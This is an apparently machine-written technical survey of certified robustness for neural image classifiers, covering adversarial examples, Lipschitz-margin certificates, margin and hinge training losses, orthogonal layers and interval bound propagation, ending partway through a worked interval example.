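# Certified robustness of neural classifiers: margin losses and extra-class training

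## How a gap between class scores becomes a guaranteed radius

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Certified robustness is a proof, for one particular input, that no change smaller than a stated size can alter that label. Networks trained in the usual way rarely admit a useful proof, so much of the work concerns training. One family of methods adds a required gap between class scores to the training loss. Another gives the network an extra output class, which scores highest whenever the gap is too small to support a proof. Both use the same short calculation to convert a gap between scores into a distance between inputs.

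The problem that certified robustness addresses came to light in 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing. Finding the smallest change is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the target label. This worked on every image they tried, with changes that were hard to see, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently found the same weakness while working on computer security. The usual illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026),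 is a photograph that a network labels "panda" and a copy that people can't tell apart from it but the network labels wrongly.

Random noise does far less damage than tailored changes of the same size. One of the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.64%. Tailored changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Some of the tailored images also fooled networks with other architectures or other training data, so a quirk of one training run cannot explain the errors. Depth is not the cause either, since linear classifiers have the same problem, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*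 (2014).

### Scores, budgets and accuracies

For each class $i$ the network computes a score, or logit, $f_i(x)$, and the prediction $F(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class $y$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}},\qquad -\log p_y=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{f_i(x)-f_y(x)}\Big).$$

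The second form shows that the loss depends only on differences between scores. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change considered, measured in some norm. In the Euclidean norm, written $\ell_2$, the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input values. An $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, about 0.141, is common for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. An attacker could use up this budget by moving one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or by moving all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single input value.

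A classifier is locally robust at $x$ if it gives the same prediction at every point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$:

$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;F(x')=F(x).$$

No useful classifier has this property everywhere, because some points lie right next to a boundary between two classes. What one can measure is how often it holds on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and for which, in addition, a proof establishes local robustness at $\varepsilon$. (Papers also call this verified-robust accuracy, VRA, or certified robust accuracy, CRA.)

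### Attacks and proofs

Attacking a network is a relatively quick way to assess its robustness. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the $\varepsilon$-ball. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) used PGD with $\varepsilon = 36/255$ on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy fell from 85.7% on clean inputs to 31.9%. The lower figure is only an upper limit on the share of inputs at which the network is both right and robust. Each successful attack proves that the network isn't robust at that input, but a better attack might have succeeded where PGD failed.

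For each training input, adversarial training searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that this search only approximates the worst perturbation, so training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. The trained network therefore has no robustness guarantee, and researchers can measure its robustness only with the attacks available to them.

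Defences that rested on such measurements have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, and circumvented seven. Some had only spoiled the gradients that standard attacks follow, so adversarial examples still existed but were harder to find. The natural remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs against the particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. They also concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, which makes it hard to see how much testing would be enough.

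A certificate avoids the regress because it covers every perturbation within the budget, including those that no one has thought of. But it proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will also label every input within the certified radius as a dog. This is why certified accuracy counts only the inputs that the network also classifies correctly. Brau and colleagues add that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, and a linear classifier may be easy to fool even though an exact formula gives the distance from each input to the decision boundary.

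Complete verification, the most exact way to obtain a proof, encodes the network and the $\varepsilon$-ball as a system of constraints. A solver then either confirms that the input is robust or returns a counterexample. For networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values by zero), the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm keeps the running time manageable in every case as the network grows. Leino and colleagues note that such tools run out of memory or time out after minutes or hours on moderately large convolutional networks. Faster verifiers relax the problem, for instance by tracking an interval of possible values for each neuron, but they fail to certify some inputs that are robust.

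Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent label. The clearer the majority, the larger the radius within which that label provably cannot change. The method works with any network and often certifies more inputs than deterministic methods do. But the guarantee holds only with high probability (evaluations typically accept an error rate of about 0.1%), and certifying one input can take as many as 100,000 samples. Leino and colleagues report that smoothing took over ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while their own network, which uses the kind of certificate derived below, took 0.4 seconds.

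### From margin to radius

The fast certificate starts from a limit on how steep the network is. The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest $K$ for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a differentiable function with a single output and a convex domain, it equals the largest gradient norm on that domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). A proof can use any known upper bound on the constant, but a larger bound gives a smaller guaranteed radius.

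Suppose that the vector of all scores has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ in the Euclidean norm, and that the network predicts class $j$ at $x$. Moving the input by $\delta$ then moves the score vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The gap between $j$ and a rival $i$ closes fastest if the whole movement goes into lowering $f_j$ and raising $f_i$ by equal amounts, $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$ each. In symbols, with $e_j$ and $e_i$ the unit vectors for the two classes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

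$$\big|(f_j-f_i)(x+\delta)-(f_j-f_i)(x)\big|=\big|\langle e_j-e_i,\;f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rangle\big|\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

So each score difference has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt2L$, and no rival can overtake $j$ as long as

$$\|\delta\|<\frac{f_j(x)-\max_{i\neq j}f_i(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The factor $\sqrt2$ comes from using the Euclidean norm. If we measure both inputs and scores in $\ell_\infty$, the same argument gives a factor of 2, because both scores can then move by the full amount at once.

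One can do better by bounding each score difference directly. Let $K_{ji}$, the margin Lipschitz constant, be the Lipschitz constant of $f_j-f_i$, or an upper bound on it. The certified radius becomes

$$r(x)=\min_{i\neq j}\frac{f_j(x)-f_i(x)}{K_{ji}}.$$

In most networks the last layer is linear, $f_i(x)=w_i\cdot h(x)+b_i$, where $h$ stands for all the layers below. The difference of two scores is then $(w_j-w_i)\cdot h(x)$ plus a constant, so if $L_h$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of $h$ one may take

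$$K_{ji}=\|w_j-w_i\|\,L_h.$$

When two classes have similar weight vectors, their scores rise and fall together, so changing the input has little effect on the gap between them. The cruder bound $\sqrt2L$ does not account for this similarity.

A small made-up case shows how much that can matter. Let $L_h=2$, and let the last layer have weights $(1,0)$ for "cat", $(1,\,0.5)$ for "dog" and $(-1,0)$ for "truck". On some photograph the scores are 3.0, 2.0 and −0.6, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 72%, 26% and 2%. The largest factor by which the last layer can stretch a vector is about 1.76, so $L\approx3.51$, and the crude radius is $1.0/(\sqrt2\times3.51)\approx0.20$. For the sharper one:

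| Rival | Gap to "cat" | $\lVert w_j-w_i\rVert$ | $K_{ji}$ | Gap divided by $K_{ji}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| truck | 3.6 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

The certified radius is 0.9, more than four times the crude figure, so a budget of 0.5 would pass the test based on this radius but fail the crude one. "Truck" limits the radius, rather than the runner-up. It is far behind on score, but its gap can close four times as fast.

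### Bounding the constant of a deep network

All of this presupposes a number for $L$ or $L_h$. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, recall, so in practice everyone works with upper bounds. The simplest goes back to Szegedy and colleagues and treats the network as a chain of layers. If one layer can stretch a change by a factor of at most $K_1$ and the next by at most $K_2$, the two together can stretch it by at most $K_1K_2$. Hence

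$$L\le\prod_k K_k .$$

ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. For a linear layer $x\mapsto Wx+b$, the bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted, so the constant is the spectral norm $\|W\|$. This is the largest singular value of $W$ and the greatest factor by which $W$ lengthens any vector. Convolutions are also linear layers, as is batch normalisation after training. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, as residual networks do, their constants add.

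The usual way to compute a spectral norm is the power method, which starts from a random unit vector $u$ and repeatedly replaces it with $W^\top Wu$, rescaled to length one. Each round multiplies the component of $u$ along every singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates and $\|Wu\|$ approaches $\|W\|$. With singular values 3 and 1 and a start halfway between the two directions, the successive estimates are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. For a convolution, Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid writing out the matrix by obtaining $W^\top Wu$ as the gradient of $\tfrac12\|Wu\|^2$, which any deep-learning library can compute.

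The estimates approach the constant from below, so stopping early understates the constant and overstates the radius, which can make a certificate false. This does little harm during training, where Tsuzuku and colleagues and Leino and colleagues run only a few rounds per step. Both keep $u$ from one step to the next because the weights change slowly. Before certifying anything, Leino and colleagues run the method to convergence. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead add an error term that turns the estimate into an upper bound with high probability; with 128 random starts, the chance of failure is below $10^{-12}$. Either way, the computation happens once, after training, and certifying a new input then takes one pass through the network.

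The product bound can be loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the same input by its maximum amount. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. For ten such pairs in sequence, with or without ReLUs in between, the bound exceeds a million while the true Lipschitz constant is still 1. Real networks are less extreme, but Xu and Sivaranjani call the product bound "highly conservative". The best-known tighter bounds come from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, and require a lot of computation for deep networks.

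Using a global constant also adds slack, because it covers the steepest place in the whole input space, while robustness at $x$ depends only on how the network behaves within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A local Lipschitz constant considers only pairs of points in that ball, so it is never larger than the global one. Xu and Sivaranjani bound the local constant by working out, layer by layer, which slopes each activation can take within the ball. A ReLU whose input stays negative throughout, for example, contributes nothing. But the bound has to be recomputed for every new input, and during training for every example in every batch.

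Leino and colleagues proved that, in principle, if local constants certify a finite set of points at budget $\varepsilon$, a global constant can certify the same points at the same budget, though possibly with a different classifier. Two of these points with different labels must lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise their midpoint would be within $\varepsilon$ of both and would need two labels. A new classifier can therefore place its boundary halfway between differently labelled neighbours and score each point by its distance to that boundary divided by $\varepsilon$. The score has slope at most $1/\varepsilon$ everywhere, and every point in the set lies more than $\varepsilon$ from the boundary, so the global constant certifies all of them. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a network, and that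 even if it does, the product bound may exceed the network's true constant.

### Why an ordinary network gets almost nothing

Networks trained without regard to certification get guaranteed radii too small to be useful. Leino and colleagues computed a global upper bound of $1.2\times10^7$ on the Lipschitz constant of a standard CIFAR-10 network. With that bound, certifying a budget of 36/255 would require the winning score to lead by about 1.7 million. A lead of 10, which corresponds to near certainty after softmax, gives a radius of less than one millionth, while changing a single colour value by one step moves the input by about 0.004. The network's certified accuracy was 0.0% and its accuracy under PGD was 31.9%. The true share of predictions that are both robust and correct lies somewhere between the two, and the certificate does not narrow that range.

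How much of the failure comes from the bound, and how much from the network? Tsuzuku and colleagues took a smaller network apart to find out. Its median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one brightness step in nine pixels. The median size of the perturbations that an attack actually found was 0.97, some eighty times larger. They put most of the discrepancy down to the product bound, which was about 40 times the global constant as they estimated it. Using a global instead of a local constant accounted for a factor of only 1.13, and the remaining distance between the local certificate and the attack for 1.82. (They estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they could find, which may be too low, so 40 is probably on the high side.)

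A better bound would not have been enough for the CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues. The steepest slopes they could find close to test images averaged 96.2. That is far below $10^7$, but even a perfect local bound would require an average lead of at least about 14 at the same budget. The network is steep near its data, and ordinary training with cross-entropy rewards large gaps without penalizing steepness. In the cat photograph example, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten changes the scores to 30, 20 and −6, raises the probability of "cat" from 72% to over 99.99%, and reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.33 to almost nothing. Every $K_{ji}$ also grows tenfold, so the certified radius stays at 0.9. When Leino and colleagues included the Lipschitz bound in the training objective, the global bound on CIFAR-10 fell from $1.2\times10^7$ to 15.8, and the lead required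 for a certificate fell from 1.7 million to about 2.2.

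## 2018 to 2020: adding the required margin to the training loss

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself give large certified radii, because scaling all the scores down lowers the constant but leaves every radius unchanged, as scaling them up did for the cat photograph. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers (except attention) has a finite constant, and that bounding it more tightly does not move the decision boundary away from the data. Only training can move the boundary, but plain cross-entropy contains neither $\varepsilon$ nor $L$, so it does not target a gap of $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$.

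Demanding a fixed gap while ignoring $L$ doesn't work either. In *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Kesidis, Miller and Xiang (2019) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 to score the true class at least 50 above every other class, and another to score it at least 150 above. Both networks met their targets on every training image. Their clean accuracy was 85.49% and 85.37%, compared with 86.70% for a network trained with cross-entropy. On adversarial images designed to fool the cross-entropy network, that network's accuracy was 6.0%, and both margin-trained networks reached 10.08%. Tripling the gap made no difference to adversarial accuracy, as one would expect if the second network had simply learned larger scores. Both margin-trained networks are probably less robust than this result suggests, because the adversarial images weren't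 designed to fool them.

### Lipschitz-margin training

In 2018 Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed a loss in which the required gap depends on the network's current Lipschitz bound. For the certificate to cover a budget $\varepsilon$ at an input of class $y$, the scores must satisfy

$$f_y(x)\ge f_i(x)+\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i\neq y.$$

Lipschitz-margin training (LMT) turns this condition into a handicap for the true class. Each training step does the following:

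1. compute the scores for a batch of inputs;
2. estimate $L$ from the current weights;
3. add $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ to every score except the true class's;
4. apply softmax and cross-entropy to the altered scores;
5. update the weights along the gradient, including the part that flows through $L$.

After training, the network makes its predictions from the unaltered scores. The loss on one input is

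$$\ell=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{f_i(x)-f_y(x)+\sqrt2L\varepsilon}\Big).$$

If $q_y$ is the probability that the altered scores give to the true class, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_y}=-(1-q_y),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial L}=\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\,(1-q_y).$$

So each update pushes the true score up and the Lipschitz bound down, and both pressures fade as $q_y$ approaches 1.

For the same photograph, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $L\approx3.51$, the offset is 2.49. It raises "dog" from 2.0 to 4.49 and "truck" from −0.6 to 1.89, while "cat" stays at 3.0. The probability of "cat" falls from 72% to 17%, and the loss rises from 0.33 to 1.75. Multiplying the last layer by ten, which nearly eliminated the plain loss, now increases the loss to about 14.9, because the offset was already larger than the gap between "cat" and "dog" and both grow tenfold.

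With the sharper constants $K_{ji}$, the offsets are 0.5 for "dog" and 2.0 for "truck", so the photograph meets the target and the loss is 0.59. Larger weights now lower the loss without changing the certified radius. The new loss therefore removes the incentive to scale up the weights only on inputs that still miss their target.

Estimating $L$ takes little computation, since the single round of the power method at each step adds about as much as one more image in the batch. Batch normalisation scales each channel separately, so the power method can settle on one channel and stay there even after another channel's factor has become larger. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the vector at every step.

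They also found the loss unstable as written, and softened it in two ways. The budget starts small and grows to its full value over the first five epochs (passes through the training data). And they multiply the offset by a factor

$$\alpha=\min_{i\neq y}\,\max\Big(0,\ \min\Big(1,\ \frac{f_y(x)-f_i(x)}{\sqrt2L\varepsilon}\Big)\Big),$$

which they treat as a constant when computing gradients. On a misclassified input $\alpha$ is zero, so the network gets ordinary cross-entropy and no pressure on $L$. On an input that is correct but not certified, the offset shrinks to the size of the current gap, so that the closest rival exactly ties with the true class. In the photograph, with the cruder bound, "dog" would rise to 3.0 rather than 4.49. Only inputs that already meet the target face the full offset.

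The choice of $\varepsilon$ affects how much accuracy the network loses. If $\varepsilon$ is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives the same scores to every input, which is perfectly robust but cannot distinguish between classes. The value of $\varepsilon$ can differ between pairs of classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that one might require more protection against confusing a person with a cat than against confusing two breeds of cat.

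Their first experiment used the small network whose certificates they had analyzed, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. LMT raised its median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation that had fooled the ordinary version. Much of the gain came from a tighter product bound, which fell from about 40 times the estimated global Lipschitz constant to 1.42 times. Successful attacks now typically needed perturbations 1.72 times the certified radius, down from about 80 times. Including the bound in the loss evidently leads the network to weights for which the bound is nearly accurate.

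The guarantee is much weaker in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, falling from 1.02 to 0.036, because an attacker may change every pixel at once. With the same architecture, a slower method by Kolter and Wong protected more than 94% of examples against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.1.

The second experiment used a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. As far as Tsuzuku and colleagues knew, nobody had certified a larger network. With a training budget of 0.01, LMT reduced clean accuracy from 98.31% to 96.38% and raised accuracy under an attack of size 0.5 from 20.98% to 55.11%. Two rival methods that limit the norms of the weight matrices did no better than the ordinary network against attacks of that size. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which can undo the limits on the weights and which those methods do not account for.

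The certificates on this network were much weaker. More than half of the test images received a radius above 0.029, which covers a change of one brightness step in about 55 of the 3,072 input values. The attack at 0.5, a radius about seventeen times larger, also failed on more than half of the test images. It ran for 100 iterations from a single starting point and may have missed adversarial examples, but the product bound is probably also very loose for a network this deep. Raising the training budget to 0.1 and modifying the architecture brought the median radius above 0.08 but reduced clean accuracy to 86%.

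### Charging only for the shortfall

A simpler loss charges an input for the amount by which its margin falls short of the target, and nothing otherwise. With $m(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y}f_i(x)$,

$$\ell_{\text{hinge}}=\max\big(0,\ \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon-m(x)\big).$$

This is the hinge loss of support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, with a Lipschitz constant in the target. As Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, set out, one can either use the current constant in the target, as here, or ask for a fixed margin and keep the constant small by other means. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, fixed the constant through the architecture and summed the charge over all rivals:

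$$\sum_{i\neq y}\max\big(0,\ \kappa-(f_y(x)-f_i(x))\big).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the required gap between the true class's logit and any rival's, which would be $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ for an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$. A rival class contributes to the sum only if the true class's logit minus its own is less than $\kappa$.

The hinge and softmax losses differ most on inputs whose margin already meets the target. Let $u=m-\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ be the surplus. With two classes, and ignoring the stabilising factor $\alpha$, the hinge loss is $\max(0,-u)$ and the softmax loss is $\log(1+e^{-u})$. In the table, "pull" is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the margin.

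| Surplus $u$ | Hinge loss | Hinge pull | Softmax loss | Softmax pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Once an input meets the target, its hinge loss has zero gradient with respect to both the margin and $L$, while its softmax loss still decreases as the margin grows. The extra margin can help on new data. In Kesidis and colleagues' experiment, every training image reached its required gap, but many test images did not. But a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can't increase all its margins at will. Moving the boundary away from one image may bring it closer to another, so it makes sense to concentrate on the images that still fail. The hinge loss does this, and setting $\kappa$ somewhat above what the certificate needs still provides some spare margin.

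Anil and colleagues found the hinge loss more effective than LMT's offset, but they give no figures. Part of the reason may be that softmax has a fixed scale. In a network with $L=1$, a budget of 36/255 requires a gap of only 0.2. The loss gradient has magnitude 0.50 for an input with exactly that gap and 0.45 for one with twice the gap, so training pushes on both almost equally. Losch and colleagues make a similar criticism of softmax margin losses, and later methods adjust the scale with a temperature.

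### Layers that preserve slope

Fixing the constant through the architecture means making every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product bound is 1. (For a larger constant $K$, one multiplies the output by $K$.) The obvious way is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which guarantees the bound but usually leaves the network much less steep than the bound allows. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) explain how this happens in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. During backpropagation, a 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten the gradient but cannot lengthen it, so small reductions accumulate over many layers. The certificate still divides the margin by the full constant, so if the true slope is half the permitted slope, the network can reach at most half the margin, and therefore at most half the certified radius, at a given distance from the boundary.

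ReLU is one of the main causes. The function $|x|$ has slope of magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero, and a ReLU network can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)$ and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so scaling both down to norm 1 leaves $|x|/2$. The slope is halved because, at any nonzero $x$, one of the two units outputs zero and so adds nothing to the slope.

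Anil and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They considered networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and an activation that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1. Any such network whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere is linear. The proof starts at the last layer. For the output's gradient to have length 1, the activation of every unit with a nonzero weight must have slope 1, so it acts as a straight line. The last two layers therefore collapse into one linear layer, and the same argument applies to the layer below.

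The theorem alone doesn't establish that ReLU does harm in practice, because classifiers don't need slope 1 everywhere, but measurements by Anil and colleagues give stronger evidence. They trained two networks on MNIST, both with Lipschitz constants of at most 10, and measured how much each stretched small changes to the training images. The factors ranged from about 4 to 8 for ReLU and from 9 to 10 for an activation called GroupSort. When they tightened the limit, more of the units in ReLU networks stayed active. In the worst case, about 10% of the units were active on every input and therefore acted as linear units.

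GroupSort divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair and is called MaxMin or MinMax. MaxMin can reproduce $|x|$ exactly. A layer of norm 1 maps $x$ to $(x/\sqrt2,\,-x/\sqrt2)$, MaxMin returns $(|x|/\sqrt2,\,-|x|/\sqrt2)$, and a final layer with weights $(1/\sqrt2,\,-1/\sqrt2)$ returns $|x|$.

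A harder test was to fit a cone of slope 1 in 128 dimensions, where a perfect fit scores 1.00. Three-layer networks scored 0.51 with ReLU, 0.87 with MaxMin and 1.00 when they sorted the whole layer, but sorting whole layers often makes training harder.

The weight matrices must preserve length too, so Anil and colleagues made them orthogonal, with every singular value equal to 1. They used an iterative method by Björck and Bowie, whose simplest version replaces a matrix $A$ with $\tfrac32A-\tfrac12AA^\top A$. This changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four rounds. Two or three rounds per step are enough during training, with 15 or more at the end so that the constraint holds tightly before the network is used. The finished network stores the orthogonal matrices, so running it takes no extra computation.

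Tsuzuku and colleagues objected to this kind of constraint in 2018, arguing that a layer that preserves every direction cannot discard useless features. Anil and colleagues proved that orthogonal weights involve no loss of generality for functions with slope 1 almost everywhere, but their proof does not cover classifiers in general. The objection is weaker for layers with fewer outputs than inputs because, as Luo and colleagues note, such layers send some directions to zero and preserve lengths only in the rest.

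Anil and colleagues showed that MaxMin networks with weights bounded in a norm suited to $\ell_\infty$ can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. They left open whether the same holds when the spectral norm is bounded, because their proof stacks two networks side by side, which can increase that norm. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) has since proved a similar result for a class of 1-Lipschitz residual networks that use MaxMin.

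To test robustness, Anil and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with the hinge loss, an $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant of $K=1000$, and a required margin of $\kappa=Ka$, where $a$ was 0.1 or 0.3. Under the paper's definition of $K$, certifying an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\varepsilon$ takes a margin above $2K\varepsilon$, so a margin of $Ka$ guarantees a radius of $a/2$. (The paper prints the condition as a margin above $K\varepsilon/2$.) The table shows error rates under PGD, not certified error rates.

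| Training | Clean error | Error at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Error at $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 1.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Hinge, $a=0.1$, ReLU | 6.2% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Hinge, $a=0.1$, MaxMin | 1.9% | 44.4% | 99.8% |
| Hinge, $a=0.3$, ReLU | 16.9% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Hinge, $a=0.3$, MaxMin | 5.3% | 24.4% | 77.7% |
| Adversarial training at 0.15 | 1.36% | 15.1% | 99.7% |

With the same loss and the same constant, replacing ReLU with MaxMin cut the clean error by more than two thirds and made the networks more robust. Adversarial training had lower error on clean images and at 0.1 but gave no guarantee. At 0.3 the MaxMin network with the larger target had the lowest error, 77.7%. Its true error may be higher, because it was hard to find adversarial examples for that network with PGD until Anil and colleagues changed the attack's loss and starting points.

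### Orthogonal convolutions

All of these robustness results come from fully connected layers, but image classifiers rely on convolutions. Li and colleagues built orthogonal convolutions from simple pieces, because a convolution's small kernel acts on overlapping patches, and making that kernel orthogonal as a matrix does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Each piece takes the vector of channel values at every position, splits it into two perpendicular parts, and shifts one part over by one position. This preserves length because the convolution only moves perpendicular parts. Alternating horizontal and vertical shifts, together with one ordinary orthogonal matrix, gives a two-dimensional kernel.

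Gradient descent cannot change the number of dimensions in each part, because it is a whole number and the updates to the weights are small. The set of one-dimensional orthogonal convolutions with kernel size $k$ and $n$ channels has $2(k-1)n+2$ separate pieces, or 258 for a kernel of size 3 with 64 channels, and training cannot leave the piece in which it starts.

Li and colleagues proved that doubling the number of channels, and always splitting them into equal halves, lets a single connected piece reproduce every convolution of their type with the original number of channels. This requires four times as many parameters, and their construction does not cover some two-dimensional orthogonal convolutions. Even so, they report better results than earlier deterministic methods for certified $\ell_2$ robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ test as LMT.

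### Tighter bounds around each input

Another option is to compute a tighter bound for each input without changing the layers. Lee, Lee and Park (2020), in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, introduced box constraint propagation (BCP), which combines the Lipschitz bound with interval arithmetic. As *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) describes it, BCP follows the set of possible perturbed inputs through every layer but the last. It encloses this set in both a ball, whose radius comes from the layers' Lipschitz constants, and a box, which gives each neuron its own interval of possible values.

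The values that a perturbation can produce lie in the overlap of the two shapes. If the ball allows a neuron to move by 1.0 and its interval allows only 0.3, the neuron can move by at most 0.3. BCP computes the worst scores over this overlap and trains on them. Like other local bounds, this one must be recalculated for every training example.

In one comparison published with their code, Lee and colleagues list 92.54% clean and 48.20% certified accuracy for BCP, against 86.48% and 40.55% for LMT. BCP was also fast enough for Tiny ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, where it certified 20.08% of test images at 36/255 but had a clean accuracy of only 28.76%.

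Larger networks could still reach high accuracy, but only without certificates. Anil and colleagues got between 94.6% and 94.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 using MaxMin in a 28-layer residual network, with either ordinary training or penalties that do not strictly enforce a Lipschitz constant. LMT did provide certificates for a 16-layer network, but its product bound was so loose that the median certified radius on house numbers was not far above 0.08, well short of 36/255, even when clean accuracy was allowed to fall by twelve points.

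## 2018 to 2024: interval bounds and a learned class for suspect inputs

De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that Lipschitz certificates are most effective in the Euclidean norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, LMT's median radius on MNIST was only 0.036, and Leino and colleagues found the product of layer constants loose. Converting a Euclidean certificate to $\ell_\infty$ doesn't help much, because the Euclidean radius needed is so large. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 permits a Euclidean change of up to $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$, about twelve times the usual Euclidean budget of 36/255. Most certified training for $\ell_\infty$ therefore relies on bounds that follow the set of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer.

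### Following a box through the network

The permitted inputs form a box, since each pixel has its own interval of width $2\varepsilon$. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a box that contains every output the first layer could produce, then does the same for each later layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made IBP a practical training method.

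For a linear layer, it is easiest to describe each box by its centre $\mu$ and its half-widths $r$. The new box has

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The absolute values appear because the worst case for each output moves every input in whichever direction does most harm. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

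A made-up network has inputs $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.3$, each of which can change by up to 0.1. The first layer computes $2x_1-x_2$ and $x_1-2x_2$, so both intervals have half-width $(2+1)\times0.1=0.3$. ReLU turns the two results into $a$ and $b$.

| Quantity | Value at the input | Interval |
|---|---|---|
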